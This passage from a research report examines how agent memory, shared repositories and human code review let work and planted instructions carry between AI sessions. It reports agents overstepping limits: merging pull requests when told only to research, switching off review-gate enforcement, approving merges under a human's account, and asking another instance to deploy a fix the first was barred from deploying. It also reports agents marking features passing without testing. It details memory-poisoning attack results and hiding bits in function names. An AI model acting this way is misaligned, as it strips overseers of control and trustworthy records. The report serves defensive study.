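These experiments mostly measure the value of keeping experience from earlier tasks, not of keeping unfinished work. In the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, each earlier task was separate from the one being scored, and the researchers restored the code to its historical state before every task. An agent that started without notes therefore still had all the code it needed. In the billing example, however, a strict wipe also deletes Monday's edited file and failing test.

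*CoReMem* (2026) comes closer to a continuing project, because each task starts from the code that earlier tasks left behind. Its notes increased the number of tasks solved per token by an average of 41% across three models, which could reflect more solved tasks, fewer tokens or both. The changed code was kept with or without the notes, so this is a milder test than deleting both. Wiping a multi-session project halfway through could reduce performance by much more than the few percentage points that most of these benchmarks found.

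### Instructions planted in one session and followed in another

Kept memory also gives outsiders a way to influence later sessions. In a *prompt injection*, someone hides text in a web page, document or message, and an agent treats that text as an instruction even though it didn't come from the user. If the agent saves the text as a rule or a fact about its user, the text can affect later sessions that never open the original source.

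In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured each step of such an attack on six models. They planted text in ordinary documents to make an assistant store a false memory about its user. When the models controlled their own memory tool, they stored false preferences and beliefs in 64% to nearly 100% of trials. False memories meant to change an agent's later actions were harder to plant in some models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 6.5% of them, compared with 97% for GPT-5.4.

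In a new session on a related subject, a memory manager retrieved false memories at least 94% of the time when those memories were meant to change actions. Once the memories were in the context, the models acted on them in 60% to 89% of sessions. The full attack, from reading the document to acting in the later session, succeeded in 3% to 66% of related agent tasks, depending on the model, and in at most 5% of unrelated tasks.

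Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, ran a test closer to the handovers in this report. After the first session, they discarded the conversation and kept only the sandbox's contents, including memories, files and application data. A new session then received an ordinary request. Across five models and 486 test cases, the planted text changed the later session as intended in 41.9% of attempts.

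Text stored in places that the software loads automatically always reached the next session's context, while text that the agent had to search for reached it about half the time. Success also depended on the text's purpose. Attempts to plant false facts succeeded 73.6% of the time, attempts to change the agent's actions 35.5%, and attempts to change its preferences only 6.8%. The new preferences had to compete with criteria that the agent already had for making the decision.

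A hijacked session can look normal. In *MemHarmBench*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested the agents Claude Code and OpenClaw with two models each. In 55.7% of the runs in which the agent had already stored the planted rule, the later session followed the rule, completed the user's task and did nothing that the evaluators judged unusual. In one such run, the agent produced an expense summary that was complete except that it named the wrong company for the reimbursement, an error that a check for task completion alone would have missed.

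### How long planted instructions last

Planted rules weakened slowly when Wang and colleagues inserted up to four unrelated sessions between the one that stored a rule and the one that tested it. With GPT-5, the share of stored rules that the agent followed fell from 70% with no sessions in between to 60% after four. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it fell from 62.5% to 50%. A few rules that had no effect at first did have one after four sessions, so the decline wasn't steady.

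In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) followed planted text through up to 60 sessions. They inserted it once, in something the agent read, and then let the agent continue with ordinary tasks using one of five memory systems. With GPT-5.6 Luna and a simple planted text, the agent carried out the attacker's aim in 8% to 21% of later tasks in the same field. In longer sequences that mixed several fields, the planted text's influence declined as sessions passed under four of the systems. Under the fifth, Letta, which keeps a core memory that it supplies to every session, the influence stayed at about 15% of tasks after more than 30 sessions.

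Existing memories gave some protection because they competed with the planted text for retrieval. When the agent had already stored about 50 harmless conversations, it followed the planted text in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and never under Letta. But a low rate per task can add up over a long sequence. Under a system called Memora, the 5.3% rate meant the attacker succeeded at least once in 45% of sequences.

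Planted text can also produce copies. If an agent acts on the text and the memory system records the session, a new entry may contain the same instruction. When Yang and colleagues optimized the text for each memory system, copies were present in 37% to 63% of the later sessions in which the text resurfaced. An operator who discovers the attack late and deletes only the original entry may therefore leave working copies behind. Deleting the original before another session reads it would prevent most copies.

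These survival figures also suggest how well expiry, the practice of deleting memories after a set time, would work. Influence was usually strongest in the first ten sessions, so deleting entries after 30 sessions would come too late to prevent much of the harm. Expiry would be more useful against a store like Letta's core memory, where the influence doesn't fade. These are inferences from how long the text lasted, not measured effects of expiry.

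### What restrictions on memory prevent

A complete wipe would have stopped the attacks that Xie and colleagues tested, because the sandbox was the only link between their two sessions. A partial wipe can leave most of the danger. Wang and colleagues showed an agent a web page with an instruction planted in an image, then started a fresh session that kept only the agent's memory files and dropped its conversation, attachments and workspace changes. In the fresh session, the agent chose the attacker's option 40% of the time, compared with 2.5% when the image had contained no instruction. A throwaway sandbox with a permanent memory store attached would allow the same attack. Removing the store can help even when ordinary files remain, as it did in the two-session test by Das and colleagues.

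Read-only memory keeps new planted text out of the store and can still provide the benefits of notes. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, the agent could read its notes but not change them during the scored tasks, so all the gains came from read-only memory. This fits DeChant's principle that agents shouldn't edit their own memories. However, someone still has to decide what goes into the store, and freezing it preserves any bad entries already there. The notes also go out of date until the operator updates them.

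Agents can also be allowed to write to memory but told to refuse suspicious entries. Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated method to improve instructions that told assistants not to save memories based only on outside documents. Against the original attack, the improved instructions cut the storage of false preferences and beliefs to 6.2% or less for every model. When the researchers let the attack adapt to the defence, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro still stored no false preferences or beliefs, but the rate for Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model, rose to 64.6%. The models still saved memories when users directly asked them to, so ordinary memory remained usable.

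Xie and colleagues tested four widely used filters that scan for prompt injections. The filters caught at most 14.8% of the attacks when the text first arrived and at most 36.2% when it resurfaced. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) also found that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory attacks. All of these defences are automatic. A person who approved each new memory would at least see the stored rule, which is easier to question than a finished expense summary with one wrong name in it.

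### What clearing one memory system would cost

The repair benchmark by Chen and colleagues and the planted-text benchmark by Yang and colleagues both test A-Mem, a memory system that stores linked notes. Their results allow a rough comparison of what an operator would lose and gain by clearing A-Mem before every task. The table's last column combines the hard and the usually solved tasks in the ratio that Chen and colleagues found, 133 to 211.

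| Per 100 repair tasks, with the longest histories | Hard tasks | Usually solved tasks | Both, in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved without memory | 35.3 | 94.0 | 71.3 |
| Successes lost by clearing A-Mem | 13.2 | 2.7 | 6.8 |
| Failures avoided by clearing A-Mem | 6.9 | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Net successes lost | 6.3 | −0.6 | 2.1 |

Clearing the memory would thus lose about two successful repairs per hundred tasks. On the usually solved tasks, clearing does slightly better, but with only 50 of them the difference could easily be chance. The separate figures for successes lost and failures avoided also partly reflect chance, because an agent that repeats a task without memory will sometimes get a different result. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* found that merely rerunning an agent can turn about as many successes into failures as some memory systems do. This variation affects the net figure less.

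Planted instructions can offset the benefit of keeping memory. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, an agent using A-Mem with a simple planted text carried out the attacker's aim in 21% of later tasks in the same field. If a share f of tasks begin with such an instruction already in memory, then for every hundred tasks, keeping the memory leads to about 21f hijacked tasks and 2.1 more successful repairs. The two numbers are equal when f is about 0.1, or one task in ten.

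This calculation combines different models and kinds of work, and neither benchmark measures how often real memories contain planted instructions. The calculation also treats a hijacked task as no worse than a failed repair. But a hijacked task may send money or data to the wrong place without anyone noticing, while running the tests usually reveals a failed repair. If a hijacked task does ten times as much damage, clearing the memory becomes worthwhile once about one task in a hundred begins with a planted instruction.

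## How much human review of commits holds back

Most of the defences in the memory experiments were automatic. With a review gate, a person instead decides whether one session's work enters the version that later sessions start from. How much the gate holds back depends on whether that person reads the change and whether a successor has to wait for the decision.

### From branch to merge

In the billing example, Monday's instance commits its half-finished repair to a new branch on the code host. It then opens a pull request, which shows every line that differs from the main version. The code host runs automatic tests on the code, and a person reads the differences and either approves them or asks for changes. After approval, someone merges the branch, and every session that then starts from the main version receives the repair.

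*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) traces these steps through 786 merged pull requests at Bashi AI, a London startup where a team of three builds credit-analysis software with Claude Code. By October 2026 the company's gate required a passing test and an approval from an account other than the author's. In one typical case, an engineer's account proposed a 922-line change, with markers showing that an agent had worked on it. The test passed, a script updated the branch with the latest version of main, another account approved the result, the test passed again, and the merge followed within a minute. GitHub cancelled an approval whenever the code changed afterwards, which happened 106 times in under three weeks.

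Tests usually run before a human approves or rejects a commit, so their logs can come from code that nobody has approved. The same is true of any compiled files that the test system keeps in a build cache to speed up later runs.

### What a successor can read without approval

Bashi AI protected only its main and production branches. Its agents often built a *stack*, a chain of pull requests in which each one starts from the branch of the one before, so they could keep working while earlier parts awaited approval. On 14 October, an agent merged the upper seven pull requests of an eight-part stack into the branches below them in 58 seconds. For six of the seven, the engineer's approval applied to an older version, and no test had started on the new one. The agent could still merge them because the approval and test requirements did not cover those branches. The combined change of 1,325 lines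 needed a new approval and a new test before it could enter the main branch, and it received both.

The company's agents also passed on plenty of text without a reviewer's approval. Each session ended with a written handoff, and sessions sent one another short messages. Over two and a half weeks, 45 corrections to the agents' behaviour went into memory files for later sessions to read. Technical controls fully enforced only three of these corrections.

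Rejected work also stays readable. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2026), in *AIDev*, describe a public dataset of 932,791 pull requests that five coding agents had opened by August 2025. It includes the discussion and file-by-file changes for 33,596 of these, from projects with more than 100 stars (GitHub's version of likes). *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found 1,497 rejected fixes in the dataset, 46.4% of the fixes that four of the agents proposed. A successor with web access could read the same rejected code that these researchers downloaded.

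### Who reads what agents propose

Projects turn down a large share of agents' work. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), the original study of the AIDev data, reported acceptance rates of 64% for OpenAI's Codex, 49% for the coding agent Devin and 35% for GitHub's agent, all well below the rate for people. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) covered only projects with at least 500 stars and found that they merged 61% of 11,048 closed pull requests from agents. These figures describe the agents of mid-2025, and newer ones may do better.

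A pull request can be rejected without a reviewer finding anything wrong with it. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarizes two studies of rejected pull requests. In one, most rejections came from reviewers abandoning the pull request, from duplicates, and from failing builds or tests. In the other, most closed without a comment on any line of code. Many of these rejections would interrupt an unwanted project only by chance.

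In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) counted who had reviewed the 33,596 proposals from the more popular projects. They also compared agents' proposals with people's within the same projects. The percentages below are shares of all proposals in each column, merged or not.

| Recorded review | Agents' proposals, all projects | Agents' proposals, shared projects | People's proposals, shared projects |
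|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| AI reviewers only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| People and AI reviewers | 12.0% | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| People only | 3.9% | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| Number of proposals | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |

People took part in reviewing only 16% of agents' proposals overall. But in the shared projects they took part in reviewing about 30% of agents' proposals and 31% of people's, so much of the shortfall comes from projects that review few proposals of any kind. The comments differed more. In the shared projects, 26% of human comments on agents' proposals were commands to an AI tool, such as an order to fix a formatting error, compared with 2% on people's proposals. The rest included remarks as brief as "thanks".

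These counts miss anyone who read a change and merged it without writing anything. They also depend on what a study counts as review. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* draws on the same dataset but classes 9,799 of its 11,048 proposals as human-reviewed. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) uses a more informative measure that separates merged changes discussed only by their author from those reviewed by another person. The distinction matters because a developer who starts an agent and then comments on its pull request is not an independent reviewer.

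People usually make the final decision to merge. In *Collaborator or Assistant?*, Chung (2026) traced 29,585 pull requests from start to finish and found that this authority remained almost exclusively human across five agents, even where agents had started nearly all the work. Human attention may also improve a pull request's chances. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury and Ferdous (2026) examined 3,109 pull requests and found that projects merged 68.4% of those with comments only from people and 45.2% of those with comments only from AI reviewers. But people may simply prefer to comment on pull requests that already look promising.

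The volume of work has strained human review inside companies. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company whose technology chief asked engineers to double their output with AI. The study ran from January 2024 to April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of new pull requests as AI-authored. The load on each reviewer doubled, automated review came to cover more changes than human review, and people increasingly approved changes without comment.

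The company's rate of reversing merged changes stayed flat. That is reassuring about broken software, but it is little evidence about unwanted traces, because developers usually reverse a change when something has stopped working. A note that shows later agents how to skip a slow test doesn't break anything, so developers would be unlikely to reverse it.

### How often reviewers notice a fault

Reviewers read unevenly even when they know they are in an experiment. In *First Come First Served* (2022), researchers planted two unrelated faults in a five-file Java change and varied the order of the files. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) report in *Does Order Matter?* that the 106 participants were 64% more likely to find a fault in the first file than in the last.

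Rahman and colleagues then looked for a similar pattern in 330,343 pull requests from 182 open-source projects. Each additional file in a pull request lowered the odds that any given file received a comment by about 8.7%. If that rate holds throughout, going from 5 files to 20 cuts the odds to about a quarter of what they were. Files at the top of a pull request's file list later needed bug fixes 56.7% of the time, compared with 61.5% for files in thirtieth place.

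Pull requests of around ten files had the fewest later bugs, fewer even than smaller ones, possibly because very small changes give a reviewer too little context. Files with more comments did not need fewer fixes afterwards, possibly because reviewers comment most on code that is already troublesome. A long discussion is therefore poor evidence that a change is sound. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study at Microsoft in which only 15% of reviewers' comments pointed to possible defects.

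Pull requests also seem to have grown. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018) cites a 2014 study in which the median pull request changed 20 lines, whereas the typical one at Bashi AI changed 922. Bashi AI is only one startup, but He and colleagues also found that the additional pull requests at their company were larger.

Reviewers may spend more time on code they believe an AI wrote without scrutinising it more closely. This is the main result of *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking study in which developers reviewed Python code, some of it labelled as AI-generated. People had written all of the code, since it came from versions that predate October 2021. The experiment isolates the effect of the label, so it does not show how well reviewers handle the mistakes that agents make.

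Surveys suggest that reviewers work differently on agents' code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 239 developers ranked eight review activities by how much time they took. For AI-written changes, writing feedback fell by 0.81 places on average, while coordinating with others, including the person who had prompted the AI, rose by 0.38. Developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reported that AI-written changes pushed them to read less deeply or to focus only on high-level concerns. Review can still take longer overall. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-written code than human-written code.

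*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a study which found that 22.7% of the problems that agents introduced, and that automatic code checkers could identify, were still present in the latest version of the projects.

The two engineers who reviewed most of Bashi AI's changes told Manji that review was useful when they tested a change against something outside the code under review. One found a test that failed in three of five runs on their own machine, although the automatic check had passed. The same engineer had agents read the code line by line and then checked their findings. This saves time, but a person who checks only an agent's findings can easily miss what the agent overlooked.

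### How many reviewers a gate needs

Suppose a company's agents propose N changes a day, careful reading takes m minutes per change, and each reviewer can read for h hours a day. The number of reviewers needed is

R = N × m / (60 × h).

If each change takes 20 minutes and a reviewer reads for four hours a day, they can review 12 changes a day. A company with 40 changes a day then needs four reviewers.

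Twenty minutes is a low estimate for reviewing a large change. At ten lines a minute, a change of 922 lines takes an hour and a half. Bashi AI's engineers each approved 6.5 pull requests on a typical day when they approved any, which would take ten hours to read if every change were that size. Some were surely smaller, but one engineer said they usually read "a good part of the diff, but not every line".

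The next table keeps the four-hour limit. Its last column shows how much time a fixed staff of ten could spend on each change if they had to review every change the same day.

| Changes per day | Reviewers needed at 20 minutes per change | Time per change with ten reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4 | 60 minutes |
| 400 | 34 | 6 minutes |
| 2,500 | 209 | 58 seconds |
| 30,000 | 2,500 | 5 seconds |

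The two largest volumes are real figures from Anthropic (2026), which reports that it merged about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) gives the peak as 30,401 on 9 September.

Ten reviewers can carefully read 120 changes a day. If agents propose 400 and the reviewers keep to that pace, the queue grows by 280 a day. After one working week, 1,400 changes are waiting, which is almost 12 days' work. If managers insist on clearing the queue daily, each change gets six minutes, and approval starts to become a formality. The company can hire more reviewers, have agents propose fewer changes, or stop requiring a person to read every change.

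Anthropic has mostly stopped requiring human review of commits. In *How the Claude Code team does code review*, Wang (2026) explains that machines now do most of the team's code reading. Software classifies each change by risk and requires approval from two people, one person or nobody, though some parts of the code always need a person. The team wants most changes to involve at most one human, who can be the author. From June to September 2026, its merged changes more than doubled, while the share it had to revert fell by over 40%. Across the company, people review regulated or critical code and a sample of the automated approvals, weighted towards the riskier ones (Clinton, *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*).

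Selective review makes the workload manageable. If people read 2% of 30,000 changes at 20 minutes each, 50 reviewers are enough. Anthropic sells the tools that review the rest, so it has an interest in the result, but the falling reversal rate is decent evidence that fewer human readers need not mean more broken software. However, selective review leaves the other 98% of changes to AI reviewers, which look for bugs and security holes. They would catch a message to a successor only if somebody had asked them to look for one or if it happened to resemble a fault.

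### Content, pace and continuity

A reviewer can keep out content they recognize as unwanted. In the billing example, an attentive reader could approve the repaired conversion and delete the line about which slow test to switch off. That line is harder to catch in a large change, and *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* warns that unrelated material in a pull request makes reviewers more likely to miss something critical. An operator could require agents to submit notes and standing instructions separately from code. A person can read a one-page change to an instruction file in a few minutes, and such files influence every later session.

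Review can also slow a project. After Bashi AI introduced its gate, the median time from opening a pull request to merging it rose from 1.0 to 21.7 hours, although other changes in the same weeks may explain part of the rise. If each of 30 sessions had to wait that long for approval of the work before it, the project would take about 27 days even if each session took minutes. A stack removes most of this delay because the next session can start from an unmerged branch.

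Reviewers are more likely to see part of a long project than a single message. If people carefully read a random 5% of changes, there is a 5% chance that someone reads a lone note, but a 64% chance that someone reads at least one change from a project that needs 20 merged changes. The reader still has to recognize the change as part of something unwanted, which is difficult if every step looks sensible by itself.

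Review does not limit the continuity of a project that reviewers approve, since each session's work then passes to the next with their approval. Anthropic teaches its agents this way. According to Clinton, when an agent discovers a new class of bug, the company updates the relevant instruction file so that future code avoids it. If the aim is to stop successive instances from accumulating abilities, this kind of approved learning is a weakness of review, however carefully people read.

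Reviewers also cannot remove information encoded in text that looks ordinary. Suppose an agent names ten functions and has four equally good names for each. Its choices can carry 20 bits, enough to pick one item from a list of about a million, and a reviewer will see ten good names. The names are one of Lampson's legitimate channels. A code formatter can standardize the spacing, but somebody still has to choose the names. Two instances would need a shared way to decode those choices, so a message is more likely to be a plain sentence in a comment, which a reviewer has at least some chance of noticing.

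### A record, and a way to stop

The best argument for human review of commits is that reviewers don't have to catch everything the first time. Each merge leaves a dated record tied to an account and an exact version of the code. Once people notice an unwanted project, they can trace its earlier steps, reverse them and refuse the next one, as a maintainer did with an agent's change in July 2026. Wiping a sandbox leaves no such history unless the operator archives the files first.

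Clinton describes an Anthropic agent that investigates failures and may write a fix but not deploy it. After a model upgrade, the agent asked another Claude instance over Slack to push the fix. Nobody had planned for this cooperation, and the restriction on the first agent had not covered its access to other agents. A human review gate still caught the change because the gate applied whichever agent submitted it.

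The record of approvals can easily lose its value, as it did at Bashi AI. Manji, the team's technical lead, checked 263 merges into the main version from 3 October onward, and all had a valid approval. For 71 of them, the only approval came from an agent using Manji's account. Manji had made the decision behind some of these approvals and had left others to the agent. GitHub recorded both kinds in the same way and Manji kept no separate list, so nobody can now tell which changes a person accepted.

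The agents could also change the review gate, because the lead's account had administrator rights. During an emergency security repair, agents ran scripts that switched off enforcement just before individual merges and restored it afterwards. Instructions gave little protection. In August, an agent told to do research and take no action had merged two pull requests.

Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts, counting only approvals from people, and letting only people change the gate's settings. Bashi AI had not yet adopted these measures as of October 2026. With them, the record would show which human account accepted a change, but not how carefully its owner had read it.

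To stop a project, the operator has to refuse its next merge and also cut off successors' access to its branches, closed pull requests and handoff notes.

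## Long projects completed by throwaway instances

Some developers have discarded every instance but left the repository open to its successor, letting the work go on for days or months. The clearest example is a compiler (a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run) that instances of Claude wrote in early 2026.

### A compiler from nearly 2,000 sessions

Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, describes giving 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 the job of writing a C compiler from scratch that could build the Linux kernel. The agents had no internet access. For each agent, the harness started a Docker container and mounted one shared Git repository inside it. A session then went as follows:

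1. The agent copied the repository into a working folder in its own container.
2. It claimed a task by adding a small text file to a folder called current_tasks. If another agent had already claimed that task, Git forced it to pick a different one.
3. It did the work, merged in what other agents had pushed in the meantime, pushed the result and removed its claim.
4. The harness started a new session in a fresh container.

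Carlini put no agent in charge and gave the agents no other way to communicate. Over two weeks they used nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000 of computing. The resulting 100,000-line compiler can build a bootable Linux for three processor families and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. Each session used about $10 of computing and produced about 50 surviving lines on average. If all 16 agents worked around the clock, the average session lasted less than three hours.

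Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, whose work includes the LLVM and Clang compiler projects, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

Each new instance spent a lot of time orienting itself, so Carlini instructed the agents to keep README and progress files up to date. Agents stuck on a bug often also kept a running list of failed approaches. A successor could also find work without reading notes, because Carlini supplied large test suites and every failing test was a task.

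This stopped working when the agents reached the Linux kernel, which is effectively one enormous test. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel then failed, the bug was in the files Claude's compiler had built. Because the files were chosen at random, different agents found different bugs.

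Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones. Carlini added automatic tests to stop bad commits, but still couldn't get the agents past several limitations. For example, their code for the first stage of starting Linux on x86 processors came to over 60 kilobytes, above Linux's limit of 32, so the compiler uses GCC for that stage. Carlini thinks the project nearly reached the limits of the model. Earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, so the project needed a capable model as well as a place to store work.

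### What each session reads and writes

A few months earlier, Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) described a simpler arrangement, in which one agent at a time worked on a copy of the claude.ai website. When Claude Opus 4.5 had only a short request, it tended to attempt the whole site at once and run out of context partway through a feature. The next instance found a half-built feature with no explanation, and spent much of its session guessing what had happened and getting the site to run again. Later in the project, a new instance would see that many features worked and declare the job finished.

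To prevent this, Anthropic gave the first session a special prompt. That session wrote a script to start the site, a progress log and a list of more than 200 features, all marked as failing, and made an initial commit. Later sessions used the same model and tools with a different prompt, which told them to:

1. Check which folder they were in, then read the progress log and the recent Git history.
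2. Read the feature list and choose the most important unfinished feature.
3. Start the site and check that basic functions, such as sending a message, still worked.
4. Build and test that one feature.
5. Commit the code with a descriptive message and add a summary to the log.

The agents could write to the feature list, but the prompt told them to change only whether a feature was marked as passing and never to remove or edit a test. Anthropic stored the list as JSON, a structured data format, because Claude was less likely to improperly overwrite JSON than an ordinary text document. Agents still marked features as complete without testing them properly until Anthropic told them to try each one in a browser as a user would. Anthropic published no success rates with and without these files, so its account doesn't show how much difference they made.

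Some useful knowledge never appears in finished code. In *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, Mishra-Sharma (2026) describes how Claude spent a few days writing a program that predicts the statistical properties of the Big Bang's afterglow. The project's progress file recorded failed approaches, such as a numerical method that could not handle the equations. Mishra-Sharma warns that without those entries, later sessions retry the same dead ends. The program's main outputs came within 1% of an established program's, but it was not accurate enough everywhere for professional use.

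### Taking away the code or the test reports

In *Harness-of-Harness*, Yan, Su and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when successors inherit only part of the earlier work. They divided software projects into loops of three fresh runs. A planner chose the next improvement, a developer made it, and a tester examined the result and wrote a report for the next planner. Only the developer could change the code.

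The researchers ran three loops on each of 45 game-building tasks, using Codex with GPT-5.5. They then repeated the experiment without passing on the code, and again without passing on the test reports. The first row below gives the score after a single loop, which is roughly the score to expect if everything were wiped between loops.

| What each new loop inherited | Average score out of 100 | Tokens per task |
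|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one loop only) | 59.7 | 2.9 million |
| Test reports, but no code | 63.7 | 11.1 million |
| Code, but no test reports | 65.2 | 7.5 million |
| Code and test reports | 71.5 | 8.4 million |

Passing on both the code and the reports raised the score by 11.8 points. The code alone provided almost half of that gain, and the reports alone about a third. Wiping only one of them would therefore have left a substantial part of the benefit. These were small games that an agent could build in one loop, so losing the code would probably hurt a project the size of the compiler much more.

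Starting with an empty context did not seem to be a handicap. One ordinary Codex session kept going for three rounds of development scored 58.2, while two loops of fresh runs scored 64.8 and used fewer tokens. The loops also had a separate planner and tester, so the fresh contexts may not explain the improvement.

Yan and colleagues also let the system build a first-person shooter over 70 loops and several days. People intervened only to restore access to the network or the model. By the end, testers had recorded 81 issues and closed 65. Seventeen had come back after a later change broke something that used to work. Because the old entry was still there, the next planner could see that the feature had once passed and did not have to reconstruct its history from the code.

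### Projects that stalled or decayed

A shared store does not guarantee progress. Cursor, which makes a code editor, set agents to build a web browser, and its first attempt at running many of them together stalled. According to Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, all the agents had equal status and used one shared file to see what others were doing and to claim tasks with locks. They held the locks too long or forgot to release them, and twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. Removing the locks helped, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and the work went on for long periods without progress.

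Carlini's agents also coordinated through files and managed well until they reached the kernel. They had a separate file for each task and used Git to settle conflicts, which may explain part of the difference. They also ran on a newer model.

In Cursor's later design, which Lin describes in *Towards self-driving codebases*, planners divided the project into tasks. Each worker received its own copy of the code, knew nothing about the wider project, and returned a written handoff with its findings and concerns. The system ran for a week without human intervention and peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour. Everything happened on one large machine, so the browser is evidence that the workers were disposable, but not that the machine was. Lin found that agents still needed periodic fresh starts to stop them drifting or fixating on one part of the problem.

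The quality of the browser was disputed. emsh.cat's *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (2026) pointed to failing automatic builds, dozens of reported compiler errors, and changes merged despite failed checks. In a later demonstration for Willison, the browser loaded Wikipedia and CNN, though a little slowly. JavaScript was off because agents had disabled it while its engine was unfinished. They stored that choice as a setting in the code, so it affected the browser that every later worker inherited.

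The code in OpenAI's long project deteriorated more gradually. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an internal product for which Codex wrote all the code, about a million lines in five months. New runs copied the patterns they found in the repository, including poor ones, and the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up. They eventually wrote their preferences into the repository as rules and scheduled agents to look for violations.

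The same team first put all its guidance in one large instruction file. The file went out of date, and agents could not tell which rules still applied. The engineers replaced it with an index of about 100 lines that pointed to separate documents, and used automatic checks and a recurring agent to look for outdated documents.

*SlopCodeBench* (2026) tested this kind of decay by having agents repeatedly extend their own programs. None of the tested configurations passed every checkpoint of any problem, and the agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose as code from 473 Python repositories. The cost of each step rose, but correctness did not. A successor therefore inherits the faults in working code along with the code.

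### The smallest state that had to survive

Only Yan and colleagues tested the effect of removing parts of the stored state. For the other projects, the table's third column is an inference from what the developers say went wrong and what a successor could have worked out again.

| Project | What the developers discarded | Smallest state that had to survive | What also helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | Containers and contexts | The code | Task claims, progress files and lists of failed approaches |
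| Copy of claude.ai | Contexts | The code and the feature list with its pass marks | Progress log, Git history and start-up script |
| Cosmology program | Contexts, and possibly the machine when its time ran out | The code | Record of failed approaches |
| Web browser | Workers' contexts | The code and the planners' view of what remained | Workers' written handoffs |
| OpenAI's product | Contexts, and each task's logs and measurements | The code and the product decisions it did not reveal | Plans, decision logs and the index of documents |
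| First-person shooter | Contexts of all three roles | The code | Issue list and test reports |

The developers also supplied materials such as the original assignment, the test suites and a reference program to compare against, so no session had to pass these on. In the compiler project, these materials reduced what the agents' own notes had to contain. The agents still handed over a large amount of code. At 35 characters a line, 100,000 lines come to 3.5 megabytes, far more than the few thousand bits that fit in a folder name.

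### Applying the four limits

The compiler project destroyed its containers after every session. The agents lost time getting reoriented, but the project continued because the shared repository was outside the containers. Mishra-Sharma recommends pushing after every meaningful piece of work so that nothing is lost if a computer's time allocation runs out. A multi-session project can therefore continue on disposable machines if one writable store remains. The developers provided that store and told the agents to use it, so these cases do not show whether agents would find a store that nobody had given them. The developers also chose which projects to publish, so the cases do not show how often such projects fail.

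If Carlini had mounted the shared repository read-only, agents could still have copied it and worked on their copies, but they could not have saved their changes back to it. The $20,000 would have paid for nearly 2,000 separate first attempts at a compiler. Restricting only some of the agents has a much smaller effect. In the shooter project, the planner and tester could not alter the code, but their plans and reports shaped every change the developer made.

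**Reviewing every commit.** Reading the compiler's final 100,000 lines at ten lines a minute would take about 167 hours, which a small team could manage. The delays would be a bigger problem. Agents claimed tasks by pushing a file to the shared repository, so even a claim would have had to wait for a person. The browser project peaked at 1,000 commits an hour, and reviewing each for 20 minutes would have kept 333 people reading at once. Cursor had already removed an AI agent that checked all the workers' changes because it was a bottleneck. OpenAI's team made human review optional. Letting agents build on unreviewed branches, as Bashi AI did, would avoid most of the delay, but the review would then no longer interrupt the project.

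**Wiping everything but the final output.** If the whole compiler counts as one task, the wipe comes after two weeks and changes nothing. If each session counts as a task and its pushed code as approved output, successors lose their predecessors' notes but keep the code and the failing tests. The project would probably continue, with more repeated mistakes. The agents would have been limited to what one session could build only if the wipe had also removed the code after each session.

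People can still carry results past such a wipe, as they can with the oracle that is reset after each answer. In September 2026, about 10,000 OpenAI agents found a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that, partway through, the researchers had Codex gather the most useful insights from separate groups of agents and used them in new prompts. They also moved the agents to a more fully trained version of the model. The intermediate results reached agents with different weights through their instructions, which a successor receives even if its sandbox is clean.

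## The 2026 incidents in which separate runs left messages for one another

Carlini gave the compiler agents a shared store and told them to use it. In 2026, agents at OpenAI and at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, left messages in places that nobody had set aside for that purpose, although each agent ran in a separate sandbox. The OpenAI case is close to a natural experiment on wiping, because the company deleted the agents' messages partway through and new agents soon began leaving more.

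### The first message board

OpenAI trains and tests its research models in containers, one for each run. Many runs had no internet access but needed to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch packages from Artifactory, a package store it hosted itself. The runs could also write to the store, which did not separate one run's activity from another's. This arrangement breaks Lampson's transitivity rule.

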